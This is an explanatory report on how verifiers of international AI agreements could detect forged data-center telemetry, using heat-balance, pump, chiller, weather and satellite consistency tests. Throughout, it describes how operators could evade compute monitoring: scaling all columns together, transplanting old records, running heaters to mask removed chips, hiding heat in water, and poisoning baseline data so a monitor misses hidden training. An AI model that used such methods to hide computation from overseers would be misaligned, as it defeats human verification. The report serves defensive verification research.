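# Detecting fabricated data-center telemetry with physical and statistical consistency tests

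## What data centers report and how the records could be forged

Data-center telemetry is the stream of time-stamped readings from a facility's meters, sensors and computers. It covers electric power, temperature, coolant flow, water use, and logs of the jobs the machines ran. Data-center operators collect it to keep the equipment working and to check their bills. Researchers who study how states could enforce rules on advanced AI think it could also help a verifier, such as an inspectorate or a rival government that does not trust the operator, check the operator's declaration of what the facility ran and consumed. Training a large model, which means adjusting its parameters over many repeated steps, occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips draw electricity, which leaves the building as heat, and the verifier could compare these physical traces with the declaration.

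The operator usually supplies the telemetry as well as the declaration, so consistency tests check whether all the readings could have come from one real building on the dates given.

No international agreement now in force requires states or companies to hand over such records for checking. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to open a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). After their November summit in Shenzhen, they reached an understanding that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, though neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In a thinner report, BigGo Finance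 also mentions "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). None of these reported terms covers meter readings. Verification tools are also unfinished. In a non-specialist's overview, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) judges that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites.

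### From the grid to the cooling tower

Power reaches a large site from the grid at high voltage, and the utility's revenue meter sits at that connection. Transformers step the voltage down in stages, and switchgear routes the power to the halls. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries carry the load while backup generators start. Power distribution units split the power among the racks, where converters turn alternating current into the direct current that chips use. Every stage loses a little energy as heat.

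The IT load is the power that the computing equipment alone draws, and nearly all of it turns into heat inside the servers. Air or liquid coolant carries the heat to a heat exchanger and then outdoors. Cooling towers release it by evaporating water, and dry coolers release it by warming the outside air. There are instruments all along this path. The intervals below are typical, but sites differ.

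| Point on the path | What the instrument records | Usual interval | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Energy delivered (revenue meter) | 5 to 60 minutes | Electric utility |
| Transformers and switchgear | Voltage, current, power, frequency | Seconds to a minute | Operator |
| Generators and batteries | Output, running hours, fuel, charge | Seconds to minutes | Operator; fuel suppliers hold delivery records |
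| Distribution units and racks | Power on each circuit | Seconds to minutes | Operator |
| Servers and chips | Power, temperature, utilization | A second or less | Operator's software |
| Coolant loops | Flow, supply and return temperature | Seconds to minutes | Operator |
| Water intake | Volume supplied | Hourly to monthly | Water utility, or the operator if it has its own well |
| Job scheduler | Start, end and chips used by each job | Every job | Operator |
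| Outdoors | Air temperature and humidity | Minutes to an hour | Weather service |

The operator controls all of the most detailed readings. Independent records, meaning those the operator does not control, are few and infrequent: the electricity bill, the water bill and weather records. The bills are somewhat less reliable as evidence in a treaty between states, because a government that wants to cheat may own the utility or be able to pressure it.

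FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting on verification where participants considered power sensors noisy and coarse compared with the cryptographic reports that chips can issue about themselves. They still expected measurements from outside to resist some kinds of manipulation better than reports generated inside a hostile operator's building. Coarse power readings also have a political advantage because they reveal less about a company's models.

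### Power usage, water usage and existing disclosure duties

Two ratios summarise the whole path, and operators already publish them:

- PUE (power usage effectiveness) = total facility energy ÷ IT energy
- WUE (water usage effectiveness) = liters of water used ÷ kilowatt-hours of IT energy

Suppose a site with an IT load of 100 megawatts draws 120 megawatts from the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Colorado Can Mandate Data Center Transparency* (2026) sets the threshold for a "hyperscale" data center at 100 megawatts, enough to power more than 105,000 Colorado households. Over a day the site consumes 2,880 megawatt-hours, of which the computers use 2,400, so its PUE is 1.2. If it uses 3.6 million liters of water that day, its WUE is 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. PUE cannot fall below 1 if the total covers every source of power, because the computers' energy is part of that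 total. Both ratios change with the weather and the share of machines in use, so an identical PUE for January and July would need an explanation.

The European Union has the most developed disclosure rules. Since 2024 it has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report to a European database, now once a year. The figures include total energy, IT energy, water input, reused heat and the temperature of the waste heat. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt, and the public sees only totals for each country and for the Union. Annual totals are enough to check a ratio, but they can't be used to check what happened in a given week. In Colorado, where 68 data centers were operating in June 2026, the Federation of American Scientists recommends reporting electricity and water use and monitoring air quality and temperature at the fence line.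 The Federation is concerned about the effect on residents, but fence-line readings would also give a verifier data that the operator did not produce.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes much more detailed reporting of what the machines do. AI companies would log every workload in GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for one hour), with its user, chip type and time window. Every two weeks or so, each company would publish how its computing was divided among uses. In the paper's example, 64 percent goes to research that makes models more capable, 19 percent to serving customers and 7 percent to idle machines. A third-party auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen concede that their baseline method would not hold up against companies under strong pressure to cheat, and estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about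 6 percent. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI short of switching off the chips depends on something like this, because almost any limit can be evaded by doing the prohibited work on computers that nobody effectively monitors.

A chip-usage log is a set of numbers in a company's database, and power readings offer one check on it. Idle chips draw a small fraction of their full power. If a company records a fifth of its chips as idle while they are training a model, the electricity meter will show more power use than the log implies.

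### What the verification surveys conclude about power

Four long surveys published in 2024 and 2025 cover how states could verify AI agreements, and each considers electricity. They present it as more promising for finding data centers than for learning what happens inside them.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists energy monitoring among ten methods. A state could obtain grid data by espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices, then convert the energy into an approximate number of arithmetic operations. Wasil, Reed and colleagues warn that readings this coarse may catch only large violations, and that an adversary could mask the consumption or put the data center inside a power plant. As a precedent, they cite economic researchers who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were too high.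 That comparison is a consistency test, because it checks a quantity that a government reports against another that should move with it.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume an opponent with the resources of a state and consider power readings "likely spoofable" where the verifier has little access. For instance, an operator might run training 20 percent slower so that its power draw resembles that of inference (running a finished model to answer requests), and a state could tolerate the slowdown. They propose temporary access, in which an inspector reads the code while recording the power, and later readings must stay close to that baseline. They also describe compute accounting, in which an operator keeps a registry of jobs and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. But chips often repeat calculations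 to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 operations may really have taken 1.5 × 10^25, and a dishonest operator could hide work in that gap. Power evidence works best for verifying a shutdown, because a site that draws almost nothing from the grid and has no generation of its own is not training anything.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain that total energy use is a poor measure of computation because chips may run at anything from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of their theoretical speed, depending on the workload and how well engineers have written it. A few standard meters can cover a whole data center, but the verifier then has to subtract the consumption of pumps, ordinary processors and network equipment, and each subtraction adds error. Precise readings for every chip may require design changes to thousands of servers.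 Baker and colleagues propose sealing the meters against tampering and having inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. In a footnote, they suggest without elaborating that measured power could be compared with the site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat output.

The last of the four, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that large-scale power signatures reveal very little about the computing behind them but can certainly help expose undisclosed sites. A verifier could compare a state's list of declared data centers with what the verifier knows about that state's power system and look for omissions. States may resist because a detailed map of their grid would be valuable to an enemy.

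Most of this concerns readings that a verifier takes itself or at least seals. A spreadsheet from the operator is weaker evidence, so the surveys' caution applies even more to it.

### Three kinds of forgery and two motives

A forger can invent the records outright by typing in plausible numbers or simulating the building. The forger then has to fabricate every feature of the data, including the daily rhythm, the response to a hot afternoon, the jitter in the last digit, and the occasional ten-minute sensor dropout.

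Editing real records takes less work than inventing them. The operator might subtract 20 megawatts from every reading, multiply a column by 0.8, clip the peaks, or delete two halls from the inventory and from the totals. Most of the natural noise survives, but the altered columns fit less well with any the forger forgot to change. An operator can get the same effect without editing any files by recalibrating a sensor or running a cable around the meter, so that the log accurately records a false measurement.

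Transplanted records are real readings with false labels, such as last March's data under this March's dates or a sister site's data under this site's name. They easily pass checks that the readings are physically consistent with each other, because they came from a real facility. A verifier has to detect them by other means, such as comparing the readings with the weather on the claimed dates.

Whether an operator overstates or understates its activity depends on its motive. An operator that wants to hide computation, such as a prohibited training run, has to underreport its power use, heat output and water use. Any meter that someone else controls will then read higher than the reported figures.

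An operator that wants to hide missing chips needs its records to show more power than the remaining chips use. Suppose an agreement requires declared chips to stay where they are, and the operator has moved 10,000 of them to a secret site. An eight-chip Nvidia H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the move removes up to 13 megawatts of load. The operator could forge records of the missing consumption, or it could run electric heaters that use the same amount of power. With the heaters on, the meter readings would be accurate even though the declared chips were gone. An operator trying to understate its power use has no such option, because hiding consumption from an accurate meter is much harder than adding it.

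An operator can lie about the type of work without changing the energy total, for example by reporting model training as inference. Only the shape of the load curve, the plot of power against time, might reveal the lie.

### How a consistency test works

If the operator of the 100-megawatt site hid a training run by cutting the reported IT load to 80 megawatts, the revenue meter would still show 120 megawatts, and the utility would have the electricity bill on file. PUE would jump from 1.2 to 1.5, and WUE from 1.5 to almost 1.9 liters per kilowatt-hour. To make the records consistent, the operator would have to lower the readings from the racks, the distribution units and the battery system. It would also have to reduce the reported coolant flow or temperature rise, cut the water figures, and remove jobs from the scheduler's log. Each change would have to be made at the right minute in the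 records.

A verifier turns this into a test with a residual, the difference between a reported value and the value that a model predicts from other readings:

residual = reported value − predicted value

At the usual PUE of 1.2, an IT load of 80 megawatts should produce a reading of 96 megawatts at the revenue meter. The meter shows 120, so the residual is 24 megawatts. Whether that is large depends on how much residuals from genuine records vary. The verifier therefore starts by assuming that the records are genuine readings of the declared facility, with ordinary measurement error. This assumption is the null hypothesis, and it stands until the data make it implausible. If residuals from genuine records follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, about 1 percent of them will be more than 2.6 megawatts from zero. Flagging everything beyond that threshold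 gives a false-alarm rate, the share of genuine records flagged, of 1 percent. With 8,760 hourly readings a year, an honest operator would face about 88 false alarms.

The test can miss a small hidden load. A residual of 24 megawatts is far outside the range expected from honest records, but if the operator had hidden only 1 megawatt of IT load, the residual would be about 1.2 megawatts, which is not unusual for a single hour.

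If readings violate conservation of energy by more than the meters' error allows, either the records or the verifier's understanding of the building is wrong. Fraud can cause this, but so can flow sensors that drift, clocks that aren't adjusted for summer time, and operators who connect new halls to a different feed without updating the drawings. A contradiction is therefore a reason to question the operator or send inspectors.

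Agreement among the reported figures is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a forger can scale them all together. If a forger multiplies the site's grid power, IT load and water use by 0.8, the figures become 96 megawatts, 80 megawatts and 2.88 million liters a day. PUE is still 1.2 and WUE is still 1.5, though a fifth of the facility is missing from the report. No test on those ratios can detect the change, however precise the meters. Tying the figures to the real facility takes at least one independent record, such as a revenue meter that still shows 120 megawatts. A forger who knows the physics will aim for this kind of self-consistent falsehood.

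No one appears to have published a trial of these tests on deliberately forged logs from a whole facility, so how often they would catch a real forger is unknown. The nearest experiment, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), covered a single Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the chip and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training, including training under five kinds of disguise. A statistical model fitted only to declared work flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. But the verifier owned the probe and the operator could not touch it, so the experiment did not test forged readings. Kimpson also found that mixing training into the recordings that defined normal behaviour could make the monitor miss hidden training later, without raising any alarm on declared work. A verifier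 who learns what is normal from an operator's own history runs the same risk, and the "usual" PUE of 1.2 used above is an example.

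## Checking claimed power against the heat removed

PUE compares electrical readings with each other. A verifier can also compare them with heat readings, which the operator takes with different instruments in a different part of the building. Almost all the electricity the IT equipment uses becomes heat within seconds or minutes, because computers do almost no mechanical work, store almost no energy, and lose a negligible amount as light through optical fibers. The building must remove this heat as fast as the equipment produces it, or the chips will overheat and shut down. A claimed IT load therefore implies a nearly equal rate of heat removal.

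### The heat balance and its margin of error

The specific heat of a substance is the energy it takes to warm one kilogram by one degree. For water it is about 4,186 joules. Multiplying it by the mass of water and by the temperature rise gives the energy absorbed. If mass per second replaces mass, the result is energy per second, which is power:

heat removed (watts) = mass flow (kg per second) × specific heat × temperature rise (kelvin)

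Suppose that at the site with a 100-megawatt IT load, water enters the racks at 25 °C and leaves at 35 °C, a rise of 10 kelvins (K). To carry away all the heat, the flow must be 100,000,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10), or about 2,390 kilograms a second. If the operator's records show that flow but a rise of 8 K, the water carried away 80 megawatts. Either a reading is wrong or the other 20 megawatts left by another route.

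The smallest lie this check can expose depends on how accurate the meters are. Independent percentage errors in two multiplied quantities combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 2 percent in flow and 2 percent in the temperature rise produce a 2.8 percent error in the heat figure, or 2.8 megawatts when the machines draw 100 megawatts. An operator that claims a draw of only 75 megawatts creates a residual of 25 megawatts, almost nine times the error, but a 3-megawatt lie creates a residual about as large as the error. If the verifier flags only residuals beyond 2.6 standard deviations (7.3 megawatts) to keep false alarms at 1 percent, a single reading would expose the 3-megawatt lie about 6 percent of the time.

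The temperature rise is the more delicate of the two measurements because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. An error of 2 percent in a 10 K rise is 0.2 K, so each thermometer has to be good to about 0.14 K. The same thermometers do worse at a site that pumps more water and warms it less:

| Temperature rise | Flow needed for 100 MW | Error from the thermometers | Total error with 2% in flow |
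|---|---|---|---|
| 5 K | 4,780 kg/s | 4% | 4.5 MW |
| 10 K | 2,390 kg/s | 2% | 2.8 MW |
| 20 K | 1,190 kg/s | 1% | 2.2 MW |

These figures assume that the claimed power is measured by an accurate electricity meter. The chips' own power readings are a poor substitute. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an error of about ±5 percent for Nvidia chips' readings, and using them would roughly double the uncertainty.

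A forger who multiplies every column by 0.8 leaves PUE and WUE unchanged but fails this check, because heat is calculated from the product of flow and temperature rise. Reported power falls from 100 to 80 megawatts, while the implied heat falls to 64. A more careful forger would scale only flow or only temperature rise, so that the implied heat also falls to 80.

Averaging reduces random error by the square root of the number of independent readings, so sixty readings in an hour would cut a random error of 2.8 megawatts to less than 0.4. But a badly calibrated flow meter that reads 2 percent high does so all year, and the yearly average is still off by the full 2 megawatts. The verifier can partly get around this by tracking the ratio of heat to power over time. A constant calibration error changes the ratio by the same factor all year, so false reporting of 3 megawatts that begins in June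 appears as a 3 percent step. This method misses false reporting that began on the first day, because it is already in the baseline. The operator can also explain away a step by claiming to have replaced a sensor.

Heat figures in real records may also be calculated rather than measured. In *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) studied a year of cooling data from Frontier, a supercomputer cooled with warm water at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. They found that the facility's software had computed the "waste heat" columns from flow and temperature, using the same specific heat, 3,709 joules, in all 49,869 records. A verifier who ran the heat balance on those columns would find perfect agreement even if someone had invented the temperatures. The check is useful only if the heat figure comes from the coolant and the power figure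 comes from electricity meters.

The specific heat was uncertain too. The dataset describes the coolant as half glycol and half water without specifying whether by mass or volume, and Jadhav and Liu preferred a value of 3,500, about 6 percent lower than the dataset's. Elsewhere they describe the loop as carrying pure water, which would make the dataset's heat figures about 11 percent too low. At a 100-megawatt site, uncertainty about the coolant could matter more than all the sensor errors above, but an inspector could resolve it by testing a sample.

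### Thermal lag

The balance holds exactly only when temperatures are steady. When they are changing, the coolant itself takes up or gives back heat:

IT load − heat rejected outdoors = mass of coolant × specific heat × rate of temperature change

Warming a loop of 2,000 cubic meters of water, or about 2 million kilograms, by 1 K takes 8.4 billion joules. If heat rejection stopped while the machines drew 100 megawatts, the loop would warm by about 0.7 K a minute. In a more ordinary case, the load jumps from 60 to 100 megawatts while the cooling towers are still rejecting 60, and the water warms by about 0.3 K a minute until the fans and valves adjust. At a flow of 2,390 kilograms a second, the water takes 14 minutes to travel once around the loop.

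Water temperatures must therefore lag behind the load by an interval that the verifier can estimate from the volume of the pipes and the flow. If a forger calculates the temperatures by dividing each minute's claimed power by the flow, every sensor will appear to respond instantly. To test for this, the verifier shifts each sensor's temperature series against the power series, a minute at a time, and finds the shift at which the two correlate best. A sensor just after the racks should respond within seconds, one at the cooling towers after some minutes, and one on the returning cold water later still. A badly set clock would shift the whole temperature log against the power log, but the sensors would still respond in the same order.

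This check needs frequent readings. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale*, Brewer, Wojda and colleagues (2024) had flow and temperature readings every 15 seconds from Frontier's coolant distribution units, which pump coolant to groups of racks, but some temperatures from the central plant only every ten minutes. At ten-minute intervals, a 14-minute lag spans only one or two readings. The water also smooths out fast changes in power. A one-second surge of 10 megawatts would warm the loop by about a thousandth of a degree, so the loop's bulk temperature cannot be used to detect the timing of a training run's iterations.

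### Pumps, fans and chillers

The electricity used by cooling equipment provides another check on the records. In a pump or fan, flow rises in proportion to speed, and pressure rises with the square of speed. Power is proportional to flow times pressure, so it rises with the cube of speed. A pump at 80 percent speed therefore moves 80 percent of the water on about 51 percent of the power. If a forger cuts both the reported flow and the reported pump power by a fifth, the pumps appear to use 56 percent more electricity than that flow requires.

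Pump power varies with the cube of speed only in the ideal case. Jadhav and Liu note that valves, motor efficiency and any height the pump must lift water can change the exponent, and they repeat their calculations with 2 and 2.5. At 80 percent speed, an exponent of 2 gives 64 percent of full power. The verifier would do best to measure the exponent at each site, with inspectors watching as the operator runs the pumps at several speeds across their range.

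The verifier should not try to predict the flow from the computing load, however. Frontier's pumps ran at nearly fixed settings, about 200 kilograms a second from November to April and 350 to 400 from May to October. The median flow was 1.5 times what the equipment needed. A forger who simulated a well-run plant would produce flows closer to the equipment's needs than the real ones were.

Some sites also use chillers, which are large refrigerators for water. A chiller's coefficient of performance is the heat it removes divided by the electricity it uses, and large water-cooled machines commonly reach 5 to 7. At 6, removing 100 megawatts takes 16.7 megawatts of electricity. Thermodynamics sets a ceiling:

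maximum coefficient = cold temperature ÷ (hot temperature − cold temperature), with both in kelvin

For water chilled to 15 °C (288 K) and heat released at 35 °C (308 K), the maximum coefficient of performance is 14.4. Records that imply a coefficient of 20 are impossible, and 10 would need a good explanation. A moderate falsification is harder to detect. If the operator reports 80 megawatts of heat instead of 100 but leaves the chiller's electricity use unchanged, the coefficient falls from 6 to 4.8, which could also happen on a hot day or with a badly maintained chiller. The verifier needs the manufacturer's performance curve to distinguish these cases. The test can't be used at sites like Frontier, where the cooling water is warm enough that no chillers are needed.

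### Checking PUE against the weather

Water temperatures, fan speeds and chiller efficiency all depend on the outdoor air, which weather services record independently. Cooling towers depend on the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach at a given air temperature and humidity. *Cooling Towers*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, explains that a tower always releases the whole heat load put on it. The wet-bulb temperature and the size of the tower determine how cold the returning water is. Jadhav and Liu model Frontier's towers as producing water 4 °C warmer than the wet-bulb temperature, and the water supplied to the machines ranged from about 12 °C in winter to 29 °C in summer. If an operator without chillers reports tower water colder than the day's wet-bulb temperature, the reading is physically impossible.

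The effect of weather and load on PUE follows from its definition:

PUE = 1 + (fixed overhead + cooling power) ÷ IT load

Suppose the 100-megawatt site has 8 megawatts of fixed overhead and uses 12 megawatts for cooling on a mild day, for a PUE of 1.20. On a hot day, cooling might need 18 megawatts, which raises PUE to 1.26. If half the machines are idle on a mild day and the IT load drops to 50 megawatts, cooling falls to about 6 megawatts but the fixed overhead stays at 8, so PUE is 1.28.

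The weather check is most useful against transplanted records. The verifier should subtract the normal value for each hour and date from both PUE and temperature, then correlate what is left. Without this step, transplanted records could pass, because last March's readings have much the same daily and seasonal rhythm as this March's. The remaining variations should be correlated in genuine records, since unusually humid weather changes how much power the fans use, but in transplanted records the correlation should be near zero, give or take about 1 ÷ √n for n independent observations. Since warm and cold spells last several days, a month may contain only about ten independent observations, and chance correlations of 0.3 would be common. Three months of data would reduce that to about 0.18.

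Passing this check does little to rule out a forger who simulates the plant, because the forger can look up the weather too. Genuine telemetry can also match the weather poorly, since the nearest weather station may be 30 kilometers away, dry coolers respond to ordinary air temperature instead of wet-bulb, and many plants hold their water at a minimum temperature through the winter. Efficient sites use less energy for cooling, which leaves less to test. Google's data centers averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents how that research group estimates the capacity of AI data centers. All their overhead, including cooling, therefore equaled 9 percent of their IT energy.

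### How closely physical models match real telemetry

A digital twin is a simulation of a particular facility that engineers compare with its live or recorded data, and it can combine all the relations above. The best-documented example is ExaDigiT, an open-source framework that Oak Ridge built around Frontier. *Object Model Analysis of a Supercomputer with Digital Twin* (2026) describes one module that turns job records into power draw and another that solves the equations for conservation of mass, pressure and energy from the cooling towers to the racks. Brewer and colleagues give the cooling module only the heat from Frontier's 25 coolant distribution units and the outdoor wet-bulb temperature. It returns 317 values every 15 seconds, including flows, temperatures, pressures and pump power. A verifier could feed such a model the claimed load and independently recorded weather, then compare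 the output with the operator's reported values.

Published predictions are accurate enough to catch large lies. Brewer and colleagues predicted that Frontier would draw 7.24 megawatts at idle, where the telemetry showed 7.4. They predicted 28.2 against 27.4 at full load, and 22.3 against 21.3 during a standard benchmark. The benchmark error, 4.7 percent, was the largest of the three. In a test over about 24 hours in April 2024, predicted PUE stayed within 1.4 percent of the measured value. An error of that size is still a large part of Frontier's overhead, because its cooling uses so little energy. Jadhav and Liu model its pumps and tower fans as using 1,814 megawatt-hours a year, some 2 to 3 percent of the computing load.

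The cooling test also did not compare heat with electricity. Brewer and colleagues calculated the heat input from coolant flow and temperature, then checked whether the model reproduced other coolant readings. When they did compare heat with electricity, the heat removed was 94.5 percent of the power consumed. The rest probably went into the room's air. Accurate telemetry from Frontier therefore shows 5.5 percent less heat removed than power consumed, and a verifier would have to learn the size of that gap from data supplied by the operator.

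Jadhav and Liu report errors of 2.0 to 2.7 percent in the temperature of the returning water for all of 2023, measured as a share of the Celsius temperature. The typical errors were 0.55 to 0.91°C, on average temperature rises of about 8 and 13.8°C, so they are closer to 7 percent of the rise, and so of the heat. Most of this error is an artifact. The dataset's heat was calculated from the same temperatures, so using a specific heat 6 percent lower than the one in that calculation makes the predicted rise about 6 percent too large, whatever the physics. The test is therefore a poor guide to how the model would perform against an independent power meter.

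If the model's error has a standard deviation of 5 percent, which is reasonable for a model of this kind, the usual threshold of 2.6 standard deviations would be 13 megawatts at a 100-megawatt site. An operator would struggle to hide 25 megawatts but could easily hide 5 unless the verifier had long records and well-calibrated meters.

Genuine data also have gaps and don't always fit the equations. A year has 52,560 ten-minute intervals, so about 5 percent were already missing from Frontier's records. Jadhav and Liu then removed another 5 percent because of maintenance shutdowns, sensor faults and physically inconsistent values, such as readings that showed water leaving the machines colder than it entered. A verifier who treated every impossible reading as fraud would have wrongly accused Oak Ridge many times.

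### INSIGHT-HPC

The most developed system for running physical checks on computing telemetry looks for broken equipment. Kadel, Li and Chen (2026), in *INSIGHT-HPC*, used 79 days of data from 118 computing nodes (individual servers) at a US cluster. Only eight of the nodes had GPUs. The system works in four phases:

1. Statistical detectors flag minutes that are unusual for that node.
2. A job-aware phase, running alongside, asks whether the behavior is normal for the kind of work on the node, and compares nodes that share a job.
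3. A physics phase predicts each node's power from its workload and its air-inlet temperature from its power, and scores the residuals. Four rules then check whether temperature changes fit the power draw, whether the rack's power meter agrees with the sum of its servers, whether nodes assigned to a job are doing anything, and whether fans respond when the inlet air warms.
4. A classifier trained on labeled faults merges the evidence into episodes and decides which deserve an alert.

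The physics phase limits false alarms in several ways. It flags a residual only if it deviates by more than 5 standard deviations for power, or 4 for temperature, based on the spread over the previous 14 days. It discounts residuals near the start and end of jobs, when power and temperature can legitimately diverge. A violation must also last at least three to five minutes, or 30 minutes for an idle node that is supposed to be working.

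Kadel and colleagues tested the system on the last 12 days of data, which contained 29 failures recorded by operators and 140 faults that the researchers injected. One injection added 130 watts to an idle node for four hours, and the alert covered the same period. The full system had a precision (the share of alerts that matched a fault) of 0.913 and a recall (roughly the share of faults caught) of 0.817. The physics phase alone had a recall of 0.954 but a precision of only 0.361, so nearly two thirds of its alerts were false. When a GPU node jumped from 690 watts to about 915, the statistical detectors reacted, but the job records showed that a job had just started, and the full system correctly raised no alert.

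This is encouraging for a verifier who wants to combine physics with workload logs, but the experiment tested faults, not forgery. A failed fan or a drifting sensor disturbs a few readings and leaves neighboring ones accurate, so the fault can be detected from the inconsistency between them. A forger would try to change the neighboring readings too. The classifier learned from examples of faults, and no comparable collection of forged data-center logs exists. The 14-day window could also help a patient forger, since the system would adjust to false readings that moved away from the true values slowly. The rules most likely to carry over to forgery are those that compare rack meters with server readings and those that look for idle nodes listed as busy in the job log.

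### Estimating heat from outside the fence

Most of the readings so far come from the operator, but heat also leaves traces outdoors that the operator cannot edit. Nuclear inspectors have long been interested in these traces because reactors and enrichment plants must shed heat too. Savannah River National Laboratory developed a model that uses the temperature of a cooling tower's exhaust air, taken from a thermal image, to calculate how much heat the tower is releasing. However, *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues, 2009) found that the apparent temperature in an image may need a correction of 1 to 9 K. If the tower warms the air by 15 K, an uncorrected error of 5 K is a third of the signal.

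Photographs of the visible plume may work better. Sobecki (2023), in *Assessment of mechanical draft cooling tower thermal emissions from visual images*, compared estimates from plumes with observed power output and found average errors of 6 to 12 percent, depending on the weather data. At a tower rejecting 100 megawatts, that would be an error of 6 to 12 megawatts, and the method needs no help from the operator. However, *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies*, a series of six field studies at a nuclear plant, reports worse agreement for small plumes and gusty winds, and a tower may have no visible plume at all on a warm, dry day.

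Commercial thermal satellites are better at showing which equipment is running than at measuring how hard it runs. An image from the company SatVu shows heat from the cooling systems and substations of a large American site. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* gives the image's resolution as 3.5 meters and the site's consumption as 700 megawatts.

A thermal image can contradict a claim about power even if it shows only whether each generator is running. In April 2025 the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus 1 data center were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group that later took xAI to court, commissioned a flight with a thermal camera. As it recounts in *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, the images showed more than 30 turbines running. The images revealed on-site generation, which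 the utility's meter does not record, but they did not show how many megawatts the turbines were producing.

A site can also hide its heat in water. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, but they list pumping heat into a large body of water as a way to evade it. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) apply the heat balance to a site cooled by the sea. They calculate that a current 100 meters wide and 10 meters deep could absorb 200 megawatts by flowing at 0.17 meters a second, which is slower than most coastal currents. The water would warm by 0.3 °C, a rise that natural variation would mask. In still water the surface might warm by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which a satellite could detect. However, Landsat's thermal pixels are 100 meters across, and SatVu's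 sharper HotSat-2 lacks the infrared channels needed to measure absolute sea temperatures. Teague and colleagues still think underwater sites are an unlikely way to cheat, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs.

Counting the cooling equipment is an alternative that doesn't depend on the weather. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit in satellite images, measures the units and their fans, and estimates capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products:

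IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead covers heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, converts to almost 212 megawatts. Given the product specifications, the true capacity could be twice or half the estimate, but where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its results were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI tuned the model on those same cases. It expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4, or roughly 70 to 140 megawatts for a 100-megawatt site.

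Misidentifying the type of equipment causes much larger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images, which would make it harder for a second analyst to repeat the count.

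Counting the installed cooling equipment shows the most heat a site can remove, but not how much it is removing. If an operator claims to use 100 megawatts but has cooling for only 50, either the claim is false or the heat leaves some other way. An operator that claims 50 and has cooling for 100 may be lying, but it may also have bought spare units or built for next year's chips. The count is therefore better evidence against an operator that hides missing chips by overstating its power use than against one that hides computation by understating it.

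### Heat that leaves by another route

The heat balance works only if the verifier knows every route by which heat leaves the site. Some data centers sell waste heat to a district heating network. If a 100-megawatt site sends 30 megawatts to nearby homes, meters at the cooling towers will measure only 70. The heating company's bills would be a useful independent record of the other 30. If the operator didn't declare the heating pipe, it could claim to use only 70 megawatts and the cooling-tower readings would match, although the electricity meter would still show 100.

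With thermal storage, chillers can remove heat at a different time from when the machines produce it. Operators may chill a large tank of water at night, when electricity is cheap and the air is cool, and draw on it during the day. A tank of 20,000 cubic meters with a 10 K difference between full and empty can absorb 100 megawatts for 2.3 hours. During those hours the chillers might hardly run while the machines work at full power, so a test on single hours would raise false alarms every afternoon. To avoid this, the verifier can add the tank's temperature to the balance, or compare totals over a period that begins and ends with the tank in the same state.

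The most common difficulty is mixed cooling. Advanced AI sites typically use either a hybrid of air and liquid or liquid alone, according to Vercellino and colleagues. Heat carried by air is much harder to measure than heat carried by water because the air's speed and temperature vary across a duct or a room. Suppose liquid carries 80 of the 100 megawatts, with an error of 2.8 percent, and air carries 20, with an error of 15 percent. The air contributes 3 megawatts of uncertainty and the liquid 2.2, for a combined uncertainty of 3.8 megawatts. An operator could also explain a gap between claimed power and measured heat by saying that more of the heat went into the air that day. If the air handlers pass their heat to the building's main water loop, flow and temperature meters on that loop can measure the heat from both air and liquid. If a hall instead draws in outdoor air and blows it out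 through the roof, no single loop carries all the heat.

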